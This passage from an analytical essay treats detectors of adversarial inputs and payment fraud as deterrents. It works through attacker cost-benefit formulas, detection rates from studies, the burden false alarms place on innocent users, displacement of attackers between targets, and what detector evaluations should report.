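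Mixing in clean images made attacks harder to find. The test detected 90% of batches of 50 when 20 of the images were attacks, but only 35% when ten were. If 0.1% of a service's traffic is malicious, about 95% of random batches of 50 contain no attack. The method therefore suits batches from a single user better than batches drawn from all users. An alarm about a mixed batch doesn't identify the attacker, so somebody has to investigate before the defender can impose any loss on him.

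### When a weak detector deters

In the running example, where p* is 0.15 at L = $1,000, a detector that catches 30% of attacks has twice the detection rate it needs, and the attacker expects to lose $180 per attempt. The same detector would be considered a failure by the usual standards of research on evasion.

If the adversary would lose only $5 when caught, p* rises to 180/205, or about 0.88. A detector that catches 80% of attacks still leaves him an expected profit of $16, so he attacks.

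Turning the formula round gives the smallest loss that makes a given detection rate sufficient:

L > (g − c)/p − g

The next table applies this to tested detection rates, as if each were the rate for the $200 payment. The rates come from tests on images and software, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic. Three of them are from *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in which both sides can adapt. The defender divides a fixed allowance of false alarms between two tests, one better at catching weak attacks and the other better at catching strong ones, while the attacker chooses how strong to make the attack. These three rates are those at the Nash equilibrium.

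| Test | False alarms | Attacks caught | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages, original | 1% | 95% | None |
| Malicious packages, disguised | 1% | 24% | $550 |
| Verifier, familiar kind of attack | 5% | 39% | $260 |
| Verifier, unfamiliar kind of attack | 5% | 2.7% | $6,400 |
| Two tests, attack that moves parts of the image | 3% | 85% | $12 |
| Two tests, attack that changes pixel values | 3% | 36% | $300 |
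| The same, but the defender doesn't know the method | 3% | 20% | $700 |

In the last case, the defender knows only that the attacker may use any of four methods. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker cares only about avoiding detection, so an attacker who also values a higher chance of success might choose a different method.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. Carlini and Wagner's first attacker is the easiest to catch, but the detector can't deter him because he doesn't know about it. Their attacker with full knowledge may be able to avoid it. A detector is most likely to deter someone who knows it exists but can't reliably test his attack against it.

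### False alarms limit the penalty

The table might suggest keeping a weak detector and raising the penalty. The trouble is that innocent people would pay it too.

Suppose 0.1% of payments are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million payments there are 1,000 attacks, of which it catches 900. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent payments, or about 11 for every attacker. In general, the number of innocent payments flagged per attack caught is

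(1 − a)f/(at)

where a is the share of payments that are attacks, f is the false-positive rate and t is the true-positive rate. A detector with the verifier's rates of 39% and 5% would flag about 128 innocent payments for each attack it caught.

A bank can refuse these payments and ask the customers to confirm them. It can't reasonably take $1,000 from 11 innocent people to punish one fraudster, so the penalty for an automatic flag has to stay small. Cárdenas and Baras make the related point that investigators stop trusting a system when most of its alarms are false. They recommend reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real (only 8% here), for a range of plausible attack rates.

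Deterring attackers lowers a detector's precision. If nine in ten attackers give up, the detector still flags about 10,000 innocent payments per million but catches only 90 attacks, which is about 111 innocent payments for each attack caught. A manager who looked only at precision might therefore switch off a detector that was deterring most attackers.

Human review lets the bank impose a larger penalty on fewer people. Suppose investigators recognise 90% of the real attacks they examine and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent payments. If they examine one alert in five at random and the bank ignores the rest, they check about 2,200 payments per million. They confirm 162 attacks and wrongly confirm about 20 innocent payments. The detection probability is 0.162, just enough to make the $200 attack unprofitable at L = $1,000. (The investigators' error rates are invented, and a small increase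 in their mistakes would matter a great deal to the customers concerned.)

Requiring several flags before closing an account can have a similar effect, but only if false alarms are independent. A customer who travels constantly may trigger the same alarm every week.

### Displacement and attackers with nothing to lose

An attacker who gives up on one bank may choose another. Suppose two banks are identical except that the first has p = 0.05 and the second has p = 0.10. The fraudster attacks the first, where each payment is worth $120 to him. If the first bank then raises p to 0.30, he moves to the second, where each payment is worth $60 to him, and the total number of attacks doesn't change.

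The first bank needed only to exceed 0.10 to get rid of him, not 0.15. In the earlier notation, the second bank gives him an alternative worth τ = $60, and he leaves when

p > (g − c − τ)/(g + L) = 120/1,200 = 0.10

A detector can therefore look like a better deterrent than it is when another bank is easier to attack. If the second bank makes the same improvement, the attacker may return to the first or give up, depending on whether p is above 0.15 at both. The attacker can also move within one bank, from card payments to transfers or from one disguise to another. A test that records only the attacks the new detector was meant to stop will miss these moves.

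Other attackers barely respond to the penalty, either because they use disposable accounts or because they have so much to gain. If the gain is $1 million, p* is about 0.999 even when L is $1,000. An attacker who wants to cause damage may do it before anyone detects him, in which case only the penalty can deter him.

Against these attackers, a detector has to work by stopping the attack, so robust accuracy with L set to zero is a sensible measure as long as detection comes in time.

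### What an evaluation should report

A useful evaluation lets a reader put in her own values for the attacker's gain and loss. It should include:

- **What p refers to.** State whether the detection rate is per input, search, account or campaign, how long detection takes, and what the defender does next.
- **Results for attackers with different knowledge.** Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that a credible test attacks each detector directly, checks that every attack stays within its limits and reports how often the attack succeeds. Without the last figure, a weak attack can look like a strong detector. At least one kind of attack should be absent from the detector's training.
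- **Separate figures for success and detection.** For each λ, give the share of attacks that fool the classifier, the share detected and what the undetected ones are still worth. One robust-accuracy figure can't show which attack suits someone who fears detection.
- **False alarms in realistic traffic.** Use innocent inputs from the place where the system will run, including those that resemble attacks. Give the number of innocent users flagged per attacker at several attack rates.
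- **A common set of attacks.** *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares detectors only on malware that all of them catch before the attack. Otherwise a detector that catches 500 of 1,000 samples and loses 30% of them under attack looks more robust than one that catches 900 and loses half, although it ends up catching 350 instead of 450.
- **The work of the reviewers.** Report how many alerts they examine, how many attacks they recognise, how many innocent people they wrongly confirm and how many attacks they find in a random sample of unflagged cases.
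- **Expected utility over a range of losses.** Start at L = 0, and include attackers who keep the gain. Where possible, check whether attacks rose elsewhere after the detector came into use.
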